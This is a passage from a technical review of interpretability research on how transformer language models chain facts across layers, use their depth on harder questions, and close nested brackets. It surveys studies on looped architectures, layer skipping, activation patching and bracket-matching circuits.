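Pan and colleagues also report that a model forms a representation of the bridge entity when it combines the facts, but not when the question allows a shortcut. Removing the shortcuts cut performance to nearly a third. The model may therefore answer some questions hop by hop and others by direct recall, and it may use recall more often on the longer questions in MQuAKE. Liu and colleagues' results fit a growing reliance on a heuristic, but they don't establish that the model uses a different pathway for hard questions. Repeating the measurements on four-hop questions without shortcuts would be a better test, but it would need a model that can answer enough of them.

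### Why knowing each fact is not enough

Researchers who train small models on invented facts know exactly what the models could have memorized. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, along with many two-hop examples. They left 5% of the facts out of the two-hop examples, so the model saw those facts only on their own. The model could later use one of these facts as the first hop of a question, but never as the second.

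Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers, after the model had completed the first hop. By layer 5, the model had formed a representation of the bridge entity, and they could replace it with one taken from a different fact about the same entity without changing the answer. When the model learns a single fact, its lower layers can already find the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert that answer into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers must look up another fact about the bridge entity, which they have never done for a held-back fact.

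Two remedies support this diagnosis. Training only the upper layers on the held-back facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens, substantially improved the failed cases. The second remedy was to send the vectors through the same four layers twice, so that the layers that retrieve the first fact can also retrieve the second. This *looped* design raised accuracy to 97% when only the second fact was held back and to 84% when both were. On two-hop questions in ordinary language, a looped model built like Llama reached 74% and 62%, respectively. Back-patching in pretrained models works similarly, by giving the bridge entity another pass through the layers that store facts.

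Venuto and Venuto reached the same goal in an ordinary transformer by changing its training data. They showed the model each single fact a second time, with a placeholder before it to put the fact in the second-hop position. The model could then use held-back facts in two-hop questions. This worked only if the other facts also appeared in the new format and the training data still included two-hop examples. Without those examples, the model could not combine any facts.

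A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model took two steps, even when it has never seen the subject and answer together. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on single facts and on trivial examples in which each bridge entity maps to itself. Even a one-layer model could then answer new two-hop questions. Its score for each possible answer *c* is a sum of contributions from the tokens in the question:

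score(c) = W(subject, c) + W(first relation, c) + W(second relation, c).

The relations determine only what type of entity the answer should be. The subject determines which entity of that type is chosen, because training gives the subject part of its bridge entity's association with the answer. The model never retrieves the bridge entity as a separate step. Accuracy fell in both the one-layer model and GPT-2 as Lin and colleagues added more kinds of first relation. They also found direct links between subject and answer in larger language models they had trained further. Venuto and Venuto could not get the same method to work on their more complex set of facts, so this shortcut may be limited to simpler data.

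These direct links are another possible explanation for the early answers in Llama 3. Excluding questions whose subject and answer appeared together in training removes memorized pairs, but it may not remove links that the model built from separate facts.

Language models combine facts learned in pretraining more easily than facts added later. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Results from small models trained only on invented facts may therefore underestimate what pretrained models can do.

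### How long a chain newer models can follow

The stricter test by Detkov and colleagues also compared facts from memory with facts in the prompt. With reasoning switched off, their three main models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, the same models correctly answered all the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. Kimi, the best of them on longer chains, fell from 99% with three hops to 81% with four, 58% with five and 29% with six. So the models can do several linked lookups in their layers, but retrieving the facts from memory makes each lookup much harder.

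Smaller models can struggle with two-hop questions even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, on perhaps the simplest two-hop question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing, although all were almost perfect when the prompt stated the year directly.

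Commercial models improved quickly on questions that are hard to guess. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, linked facts through numbers, for example by asking for the motto of the US state whose order of admission to the union equals selenium's atomic number. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, compared with 10% and 4% for GPT-4. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

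Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. These filler tokens contain no facts, but they give the model more positions at which to compute, so it can follow more chains with the same stored facts.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could follow longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) gave 24 questions to it and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and confirmed that neither used any reasoning tokens. One series asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identified the city less directly than the last.

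| How the question identified the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last row adds only a famous fact, yet Astra's accuracy drops by about two thirds. This suggests that chain length limits the model more than gaps in its knowledge do. Each percentage comes from 20 to 50 attempts at a single question, so the table shows a pattern in one chain rather than a general success rate. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) likewise found much higher scores on tasks with sequential steps, including chained lookups.

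Astra's design may be part of the reason. *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (Kahn, 2026) describes part of it as a looped transformer, the same kind of design that let Zhang and colleagues' small models reuse their fact-retrieving layers. Subramani suggests that looping gives Astra several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, whereas OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model. Comparing accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right, because Astra differs from Sol in more than its looping. If looping is the reason, Astra could handle an extra hop by running the same components again, without new ones.

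## Whether harder questions use more layers

An ordinary transformer can't rerun its layers when a question takes another step. If each step needs the result of the one before, as in the hop-by-hop account of factual questions, the steps have to happen in successive layers, so a question with more dependent steps should use later layers. Independent steps don't need extra layers. For example, a model could look up the populations of four cities in the same layer.

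Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found no sign that models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families use more layers for harder questions. The version published at the NeurIPS conference adds a third family, OLMo 2.

### Skipping layers and erasing tokens

Layer skipping is ablation applied to a whole layer. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. They then ran it again without one of the layers and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

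change = ‖Δ − Δ′‖ / ‖Δ‖.

Here Δ is the vector a later layer normally adds, Δ′ is the vector it adds after the skip, and the bars denote vector length. A value of 0 means the later layer did not depend on the skipped one.

Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B on grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. The contrast was sharper when they skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect only on later tokens, because most layers in the second half then had almost no effect. These layers still mattered for predicting the next token, so the researchers concluded that the first half of the model combines information and the second half mostly adjusts next-token probabilities.

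Their other intervention, residual erasure, replaces the vector at one token and one layer with an average vector that carries no information about the question. If this changes the answer, the model was still using information from that token at that layer. In a calculation with several dependent steps, the tokens for the last step should stay important through the most layers, because the model can't use them until it has finished the earlier steps. But in Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens of an arithmetic question stayed important until about the middle of the model. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but their tokens for later steps didn't stay important for longer either.

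### The depth score

To compare many questions, Csordás and colleagues reduced the skipping results to one number per difficulty level. Let *e*(*l*) be the importance of layer *l*, measured by how much skipping it affects later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l).

The table works this out for three questions in an invented model with four layers.

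| Layer | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Depth score | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Question A scores (1·4 + 2·3 + 3·2 + 4·1) / 10 = 2.0. Question B, which relies more on the upper layers, scores 3.0.

Csordás and colleagues computed the score for 20 random questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and for 20 at each number of hops in MQuAKE, the dataset of chained facts that Liu and colleagues also used. The score did not rise with difficulty on either dataset, in the Llama models or in Qwen 3. This included Qwen 3 32B, which otherwise differed from the rest in that its early layers barely used one another's outputs from previous tokens, and it combined information from those tokens only from around layer 40. The researchers concluded that the models use a fixed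 amount of computation for every question.

### What a flat score can miss

The expected effect may be too small for 20 questions to reveal. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, the score would rise only from 20.5 to 21.5 if an easy question used layers 1 to 40 equally and a harder one used layers 1 to 42 equally. The importance values are also maxima over tokens and prompts. The researchers chose maxima to catch layers that the model rarely needs, but a maximum can depend on a single unusual token.

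Questions A and C in the toy model have the same score although they rely on different layers. The score would also stay at 2.0 if every layer became twice as important, because the formula divides by the total. So a model could use different attention heads on harder questions, or rely more heavily on all its layers, without changing the score.

A more serious problem is that the score counts only effects on later tokens. Suppose a model looks up the last fact in a chain at layer 50, at the token just before the answer. That lookup changes the answer directly, and processing at later tokens may not use it. The lookup would then barely affect the score, even though the experiment was meant to find late steps like this one.

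The choice of questions also makes the results hard to interpret. Csordás and colleagues picked questions at random rather than choosing ones the models could answer, and a model that fails a five-step problem may never have attempted the fifth step. MATH levels only approximate the number of dependent steps, since a problem can also be hard because it needs an unusual idea. MQuAKE does list the number of hops, but if models answer some questions with many hops by direct recall, as Liu and colleagues propose, those questions need no more layers than short ones.

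*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) also found a sign of difficulty in how many dimensions the model's vectors spread over while it worked on a problem. At a layer three quarters of the way up, this number distinguished the easiest MATH problems from the hardest. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 90% of the time in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 96% of the time in one with 7 billion. The larger model solved nearly half of the hard problems, so the measure was not simply detecting failure.

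### Models trained to take several hops

The link between steps and layers is much clearer in small models trained on one task. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions that chain two, three or four of those facts. They varied the number of layers and trained a separate model for each number of hops (facts chained). The table gives accuracy on new questions.

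| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

The models needed three layers to exceed 90% on two-hop questions, four layers on three-hop questions and five layers on four-hop questions. They also needed five times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and twenty times as many for four.

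Activation patching in a 12-layer model trained on four hops showed the same order within a single model. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect at layer 1, changing the second had its effect mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing the third and fourth had effects at higher layers. These effects all occurred at the last token before the answer, where the depth score would probably miss them. The token naming the fourth relation stayed important until layer 4 because the model didn't read it until then. Csordás and colleagues had looked for this delay in Llama.

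Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers. Their questions name the relations first and the person last, as in "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The model therefore processes the relations before it knows whom they apply to. The few tokens from the name onwards must receive everything about the chain through attention. With *L* layers, *H* heads per layer and vectors of *d* numbers stored at *p* bits each, four such tokens can receive at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, a chain of *k* hops can produce at least 1.5^k different mappings from person to answer, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits. Hence

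L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof assumes that the person named does not affect where the heads attend. The bound grows with *k* but is extremely weak. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per vector, 12 heads and 16-bit precision, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The formula would require a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops, so it can't explain why four hops took five layers in the training experiment.

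Csordás and colleagues found something similar when they trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic. Residual erasure now showed later steps using deeper layers, most strongly in MoEUT, a looped design, and in models trained to predict only the answers and not the wording of the questions. The researchers suggest that modelling the wording, which is hard to predict, takes up layers that could otherwise work on the answer. On longer multiplication and division problems, training models to predict only the answers raised accuracy from 36% to 63% for MoEUT and from 41% to 48% for a standard transformer. However, the researchers judged the use of depth by eye from four examples, and every model got one of the four wrong.

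Training an existing model on the same arithmetic had a much smaller effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, the later layers seemed to become more important, but only at the last one or two tokens before the answer. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn to use more layers for problems with more steps, and the flat score in Llama and Qwen may be due to how those models were pretrained.

### Later tests on pretrained models

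Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the layer where the model stops erasing what is in the residual stream and starts strengthening it. In the 32-billion-parameter chat model, that layer was 43 for everyday sentence completion, 46 for GSM8K and 43 for AIME, a difficult high-school contest. This agrees with the fixed-depth finding, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. For the same three tasks in a small reasoning model, a measure based on the logit lens put the transition at layers 20, 1 and 24, and the layer 1 result is implausible.

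The best-controlled test so far, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), found that difficulty had a limited effect. It used family stories with 2 to 10 hops. A two-hop story might mention Michael's son John and John's sister Elizabeth, then ask the model to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model can't spread the work over several. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and a few other larger models, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for stories with few hops than for stories with many. Most smaller models showed no such difference, and their accuracy was poor throughout.

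Curth and colleagues also patched the token that names one relationship. In longer stories, information from that token generally spread to other tokens at an earlier layer, so the model used more layers to combine relationships. An average layer number would hide this. If the model used layers 10 to 20 for an easy story and layers 6 to 20 for a hard one, it would use four more layers for the hard story, but the average would fall from 15 to 13. Curth and colleagues suspect that Hu and colleagues missed such differences by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many tokens. However, Curth and colleagues patched at most 30 stories per condition and included stories the model got wrong.

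Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. When they updated every weight, correct answers to harder stories appeared in later layers, but the models did worse on stories longer than those in training. When they made only small changes to the attention weights, the models could handle longer stories and kept their general language ability, but correct answers appeared at about the same layer regardless of the number of hops. The researchers suggest that the fully retrained models had learned to use all their layers on the training stories and had none left for longer ones.

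In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) report a stronger effect in eight models. They passed each intermediate vector through the model's last few layers before reading it, and recorded how much probability the top tokens received. This confidence stayed low for more layers on hard tasks than on easy ones. The plain logit lens did not show this difference. They summed the shortfall from full confidence over the later layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the total was 1.78 for simple coding tasks and 3.05 for hard ones.

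This is weaker evidence of extra computation than it appears. If the model is still unsure at the last layer, its total will be high even if no layer did more computation. The easy and hard tasks also came from different datasets, which can differ in length, format and familiarity. Curth and colleagues' stories differ in little besides the number of relationships, so their more modest result deserves more weight. It suggests that some pretrained models adjust their use of depth, but by less than we would expect from the number of steps.

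### Running the same layers again

In a looped model, researchers can vary the depth directly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with four layers and different numbers of passes. They added one hop at a time and stopped when a model could no longer reach 95% accuracy. A model with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one with eight passes learned up to 16, or about two layers per hop. With more passes at test time than in training, the two models reached 17 and 24 hops.

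Kohli and colleagues also let the number of passes vary by question, stopping when the output had settled and the model was confident. Questions with more hops then took more passes. This is the clearest case of a single model needing more sequential computation for harder inputs, and it uses the same components throughout. Extra passes helped only up to a point, after which the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer shrank. The peak margin was lower for questions with more hops.

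As back-patching suggested, pretrained models can sometimes benefit from repeated layers too. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, searched for ways of skipping or repeating a model's layers that led to a correct answer. For most models, the share of solvable questions that needed such a change rose with difficulty. Part of this rise is unavoidable, because models answer fewer hard questions correctly with their layers in the normal order, and only the questions they miss need a change.

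### Writing out the steps

Written reasoning gives an ordinary transformer extra depth without adding layers. When the model writes an intermediate result as a token, that token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can use it. A 32-layer model that writes ten tokens before its answer makes eleven passes, so a calculation can run through 352 layers in sequence instead of 32. The model's other internal values from earlier positions remain available through attention, but only to layers above the ones that produced them.

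In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) compared models' accuracy when they had to answer almost immediately with their accuracy when they could write out their steps, as shown in the table. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions, which Kurtulush expected to need few steps that depend on earlier ones.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
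| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% → 74% | 5% → 63% | 82% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% → 91% | 17% → 84% | 91% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% → 94% | 32% → 87% | 95% → 95% |

Writing out steps improved accuracy a lot in mathematics but little or not at all on the science questions, some of which the models may have seen in training. Within a benchmark, accuracy on immediate answers fell steadily as the number of sequential steps rose, while accuracy with written steps stayed almost the same. Kurtulush's labels for the kind of computation each benchmark requires are rough, and a second model that classified the questions often disagreed with them. The comparison measures only answers, so the link to depth is an inference from how transformers work.

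A model that writes out its reasoning can solve a longer problem by producing more tokens, without using more layers for each one. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models trained to write out long reasoning used no more layers per token than the models they were built from.

Individual tokens within the reasoning do differ in the layer at which their predictions settle, though an average over the whole text would obscure this. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) recorded the layer at which each token's prediction came close to its final form. In an example from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while tokens after a plus or equals sign settled much later. The answer, 13, also settled late when the model first produced it, but settled in progressively earlier layers as the model repeated it.

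## Closing deeper brackets

Brackets in code get harder to close as they nest more deeply, and closing them doesn't require factual knowledge or arithmetic. A line that begins `print(str(str(454` needs three closing parentheses, and each further nested function call adds one. To finish the line, a model needs some internal signal of how many parentheses are still open.

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on lines of code with one to four open parentheses. Each prompt had a comment, such as "#print the string 454", and an unfinished line of code that prints the same number. The easiest lines began with `print(`, and each harder kind had one more `str(` inside it. Every model has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so it had to choose the right token in a single step. The table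 shows how often each model chose correctly.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 100% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 99% | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

Size alone does not explain the failures. GPT-2 XL, the largest of the GPT-2 models, always failed on three parentheses, while GPT-2 Medium got 93% right. The prompts at each depth differ only in the number they contain, so a small shift in a model's scores could change almost all of its answers at once, and a model that gets 0% right may differ only slightly from one that gets 100% right.

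### Heads and neurons that work at one depth

To find the source of the errors, Rai and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of individual attention heads and MLP neurons at the last token, and compared the scores of the four parenthesis tokens. They counted a component as right on a prompt if the correct token scored at least as high as the other three. They considered a component accurate at a given depth if it was right on at least 70% of the prompts, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

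In most models, fewer components were accurate at greater depths. In Pythia 6.9B, 18 heads were accurate for one parenthesis, 7 for two, 4 for three and 2 for four. Few components were accurate at more than one depth. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 were accurate at exactly one depth, 6 at two, none at three and 1 at all four. Among its neurons, 852 were accurate at one depth, 6 at two and none at more.

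The number of accurate heads does not predict how well a model performs. Pythia closed four parentheses correctly 83% of the time with only 2 accurate heads. GPT-2 XL never closed four correctly, although it had 15 heads that were accurate for four parentheses, compared with 8 for one parenthesis.

A head can also be accurate at one depth even if its output carries no information about depth. For example, a head that favours `)))` on every prompt will be right whenever the answer is three parentheses and wrong at all other depths. Some of the decline from one parenthesis to four may therefore reflect how many components favour `)` regardless of the prompt, perhaps because it is so common in text.

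Only one CodeLlama head, head 0 in layer 30, worked at all four depths, and a fixed preference can't explain that. It was right almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. The comparison slightly favours the head, which only has to rank the correct token above three others, whereas the model has to rank it above its entire vocabulary. CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code. In Llama 2, the same head was accurate for two and three parentheses, but not for one or four.

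### Noisy promotion

Neurons are less flexible than heads because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. If *v* is that vector, *m* the number and u(t) the column of the final matrix for token *t*, the neuron changes the token's score by

m · (v · u(t)).

The part in brackets never changes, so the neuron ranks the four tokens in one fixed order when *m* is positive and in the reverse order when *m* is negative. Only one token comes first in each order, so a neuron can favour the correct token at two depths at most.

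Neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama comes close to this limit. Its vector gives `)` one of the ten lowest scores in the vocabulary and puts both `)))` and `))))` among the 50 highest. When the answer is one parenthesis, *m* averages −1.04, which reverses the order and raises the score of `)`. When the answer is four, *m* averages 1.29, which raises the scores of both `))))` and the incorrect `)))`. Rai and colleagues use the term *noisy promotion* for cases where a component raises the scores of both the correct token and wrong ones.

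They measured how common this is by counting a token as promoted if its score was at least half the component's highest score for any token. For a given token, *recall* is the share of prompts needing that token where the component promotes it, and *precision* is the share of the component's promotions of that token that are correct. Most heads and neurons were low on both measures. A few had high recall, but none had high precision. The model adds up many such contributions, and it outputs the correct token only if that token gains more from them than any other token does.

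### Strengthening the reliable heads

If a model already has heads that can close four parentheses, strengthening their output should correct the errors. Rai and colleagues ranked each model's heads by the number of depths at which they were accurate, then by a combination of recall and precision. They multiplied the output of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads at every depth.

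In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% for both three and four parentheses. Strengthening 60 heads brought every model to about 100% at every depth, except GPT-2 Small, which still failed on four parentheses. A general push towards longer tokens can't explain this, because it would have spoiled the answers that need only one or two parentheses. Strengthening neurons instead of heads had little or no effect, particularly in the smaller models.

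GPT-2 XL therefore had the information it needed to close four parentheses, but too little of it reached the output. For this task at least, a model can fail on a harder input without lacking a mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues go further and attribute the errors to "faulty" mechanisms that overshadow "sound" ones. Their experiment shows that the reliable heads contributed too little relative to everything else, but it doesn't identify which other components outweighed them. Weakening the supposedly faulty components would test the claim more directly. The change inside the model may also have been smaller than the jump from 0% to 100% suggests, since a small shift in the scores can change every answer.

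The reliable heads are partly interchangeable. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Ablating one set might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even though strengthening it is enough to solve the task.

The method was less effective on other tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6% to 17.1% but slightly lowered CodeLlama's. In a separate test that ranked heads by how well they promoted the answers to arithmetic problems, Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition rose only from 82% to 84%. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial prompts may have exaggerated the effect on parentheses.

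### The components that work out the depth

The logit lens measures only what components write directly to the output at the last token, so it misses the components that work out how many parentheses are open. The CodeLlama head that worked at every depth must depend on such components. It attends mainly to the word "print" in the unfinished line, but the vector for that word can't record the depth, because the other parentheses come later and a token can't attend to later tokens. As the depth changes, the head must change how strongly it attends to "print" or pick up something from other tokens, and components in earlier layers influence both.

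Rai and colleagues did look further back when they searched for full circuits to compare with their own method. They used activation patching, kept all the MLP layers and counted how many heads a circuit needed to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9. They counted a head separately at each token position, so the total can exceed the number of heads in the model.

| Model | One | Two | Three | Four |
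|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 1 | 1,264 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | 15 | 11 | 3,454 | – |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4,902 | 6,748 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | 10 | 8,179 | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 9 | 24 | 50 | – |
| CodeLlama 7B | 31 | 23 | 5 | 152 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6 | 5 | 146 | 157 |

This looks like recruitment, since most models need many more heads at their greatest depth than at one parenthesis. But the increase is not steady. CodeLlama, for example, needs fewer heads for three parentheses than for one. Deeper prompts also contain more tokens, so each head has more positions at which it can count. The totals in the thousands suggest that the search found no compact circuit, and they appear in models that were about to fail or already failing at the next depth. The table also covers only one faithfulness threshold.

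Strengthening heads that matter to the task can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues reached about 100% accuracy on closing four parentheses by strengthening ten reliable heads. When they also strengthened five heads from the circuit that act at earlier tokens, accuracy dropped to 4%. This suggests that later components depend on the exact strength of the signals from these five heads, which would make sense if that strength encodes depth.

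### A signal that grows with depth

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI found such a signal in a model built to be easy to analyse (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a person could follow them one by one.

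In one task, the model had to close a simple list with one square bracket and a nested list with two. The researchers removed everything the task did not need, which left a circuit of seven nodes (single neurons or channels) and four connections. The circuit works in three steps.

1. Each opening square bracket sets a few numbers in the residual stream that mark its position.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all the tokens so far. Its output is therefore the average of the marker over the text, which is higher when a larger share of the tokens are opening brackets.
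3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. Below the threshold, its attention goes to a "sink", a fixed option that contributes nothing. Above it, the head raises the score of the token with two closing brackets.

If *k* of the *n* tokens so far are opening brackets, the signal is proportional to k/n, the density of opening brackets. It does not measure how many brackets are still open, and no step in the circuit subtracts those the code has already closed. The table shows the consequences for an invented threshold of 0.15.

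| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (right) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (right) |
| The same, but longer | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error in the real model. A comment containing unmatched opening brackets made the model close a simple list with two brackets, and a very long nested list made it predict only one. The second error closely tracked the weakening signal and also occurred in the full model, before the researchers removed anything. Predicting new failures is stronger evidence for a circuit than high faithfulness on the original prompts.

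The circuit is a heuristic, and it fails on long lists even when the nesting is no deeper. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use a similar average, but failing in the same way does not prove that they use the same circuit.

Within its limits, the circuit handles greater depth with the same components, which respond more strongly as the depth increases. One of its nodes has distinct levels of activity outside any list, inside one list and inside two. Because the circuit only had two depths of list to tell apart, we do not know whether the signal would still separate a depth of four from a depth of five.

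The number of nodes is also small partly because the researchers edited the model by hand. In the unedited model, a head in layer 3 repeats much the same calculation and strengthens the signal. The researchers removed this copy and scaled up the original to compensate. They checked that the two signals were nearly proportional, so the copy seems redundant, but counting it would have given a higher number of components.

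A transformer could instead close brackets one level at a time. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer that checks whether brackets match when they nest at most two deep, as in `(())(()())`. It first compares each bracket with its neighbours and marks every adjacent pair that matches. Later layers skip the marked brackets and look for neighbouring pairs among the rest. Extending this method to a third level would take another round in later layers, so deeper nesting would require more layers, much as each further hop does in small models trained on chained facts. The averaging circuit uses the same number of layers whether brackets nest two or three deep, but it doesn't keep track of which brackets match.

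### Parentheses that should make no difference

Parentheses can make an expression deeper without changing its value. For example, `not (not (True))` and `not not True` are both true. Sun, whose circuit families for addition came up earlier, also studied how phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, evaluates expressions like these. The expressions had up to nine words and six levels of parentheses, and each prompt included three solved examples.

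Sun used the same gradient method as for addition to extract soft circuits for two groups of expressions. Expressions without parentheses had one circuit for each length, and expressions with parentheses had one for each combination of length and depth. Sun then randomly swapped circuits between the groups. If the model processed both kinds of expression alike, the circuits in the mixed groups should have been about as similar to one another as those in the original groups. They were significantly less similar, so the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

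Adding parentheses to expressions whose only operator was "not" lowered accuracy by 40% and tended to reverse phi-1.5's answer. Sun concludes that the model has not learned that these parentheses are redundant.

With other operators, parentheses can change the answer. For example, `not True and False` is false, but `not (True and False)` is true. In expressions that combined "not" with "and", or with both "and" and "or", the soft circuits with and without parentheses again differed significantly, but this time accuracy stayed about the same. Sun considers a change of circuit desirable here because the model has to evaluate the expression in a different order.

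The circuits changed in all three sets of expressions, but accuracy dropped in only one, so we can't predict from a change of circuit alone whether the model will fail. We also don't know that the model evaluates the expression differently. Any model has to process the added tokens, and the connections that do so will score higher even if the rest of the calculation stays the same. Adding an equal number of meaningless tokens instead would show how much of the difference comes from processing extra tokens.

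The method may be less reliable for this kind of input. Rai and colleagues tried gradient-based approximations of activation patching on their parenthesis prompts and found that the resulting circuits were not faithful enough to use. Their models and task were different, so this does not invalidate the phi-1.5 result, but it is a reason to check that circuit by running it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of increasing depth. Sun compared expressions without parentheses with a group that pooled one to six levels, so the significant difference could come entirely from the change from no parentheses to one level. Comparing the circuits for two and six levels, with the same number of words, would test the effect of depth directly.

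### Remembering which bracket to close

When code mixes several kinds of bracket, closing them correctly depends on their order as well as their number. After `( [ {`, the model has to close the curly bracket first, then the square one, then the round one. The standard algorithm keeps a *stack*, a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one when a matching closing bracket appears.

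Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, looked for this algorithm in Pythia 1B. They used strings with two kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and strings with four kinds nested up to 16 deep. With four kinds, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. This understates its ability, because 77% of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually allowed at that point too. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the correct one scored highest 86% of the time.

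They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP layers, and divided it into five stages.

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the kind of bracket and whether it opens or closes | The MLP and all eight heads of the first layer |
| Update the stack | The next five MLPs and three heads |
| Read which kind of bracket is on top | Five heads in the middle and later layers |
| Convert it to a closing bracket | One later MLP |
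| Adjust the final prediction | The last three MLPs |

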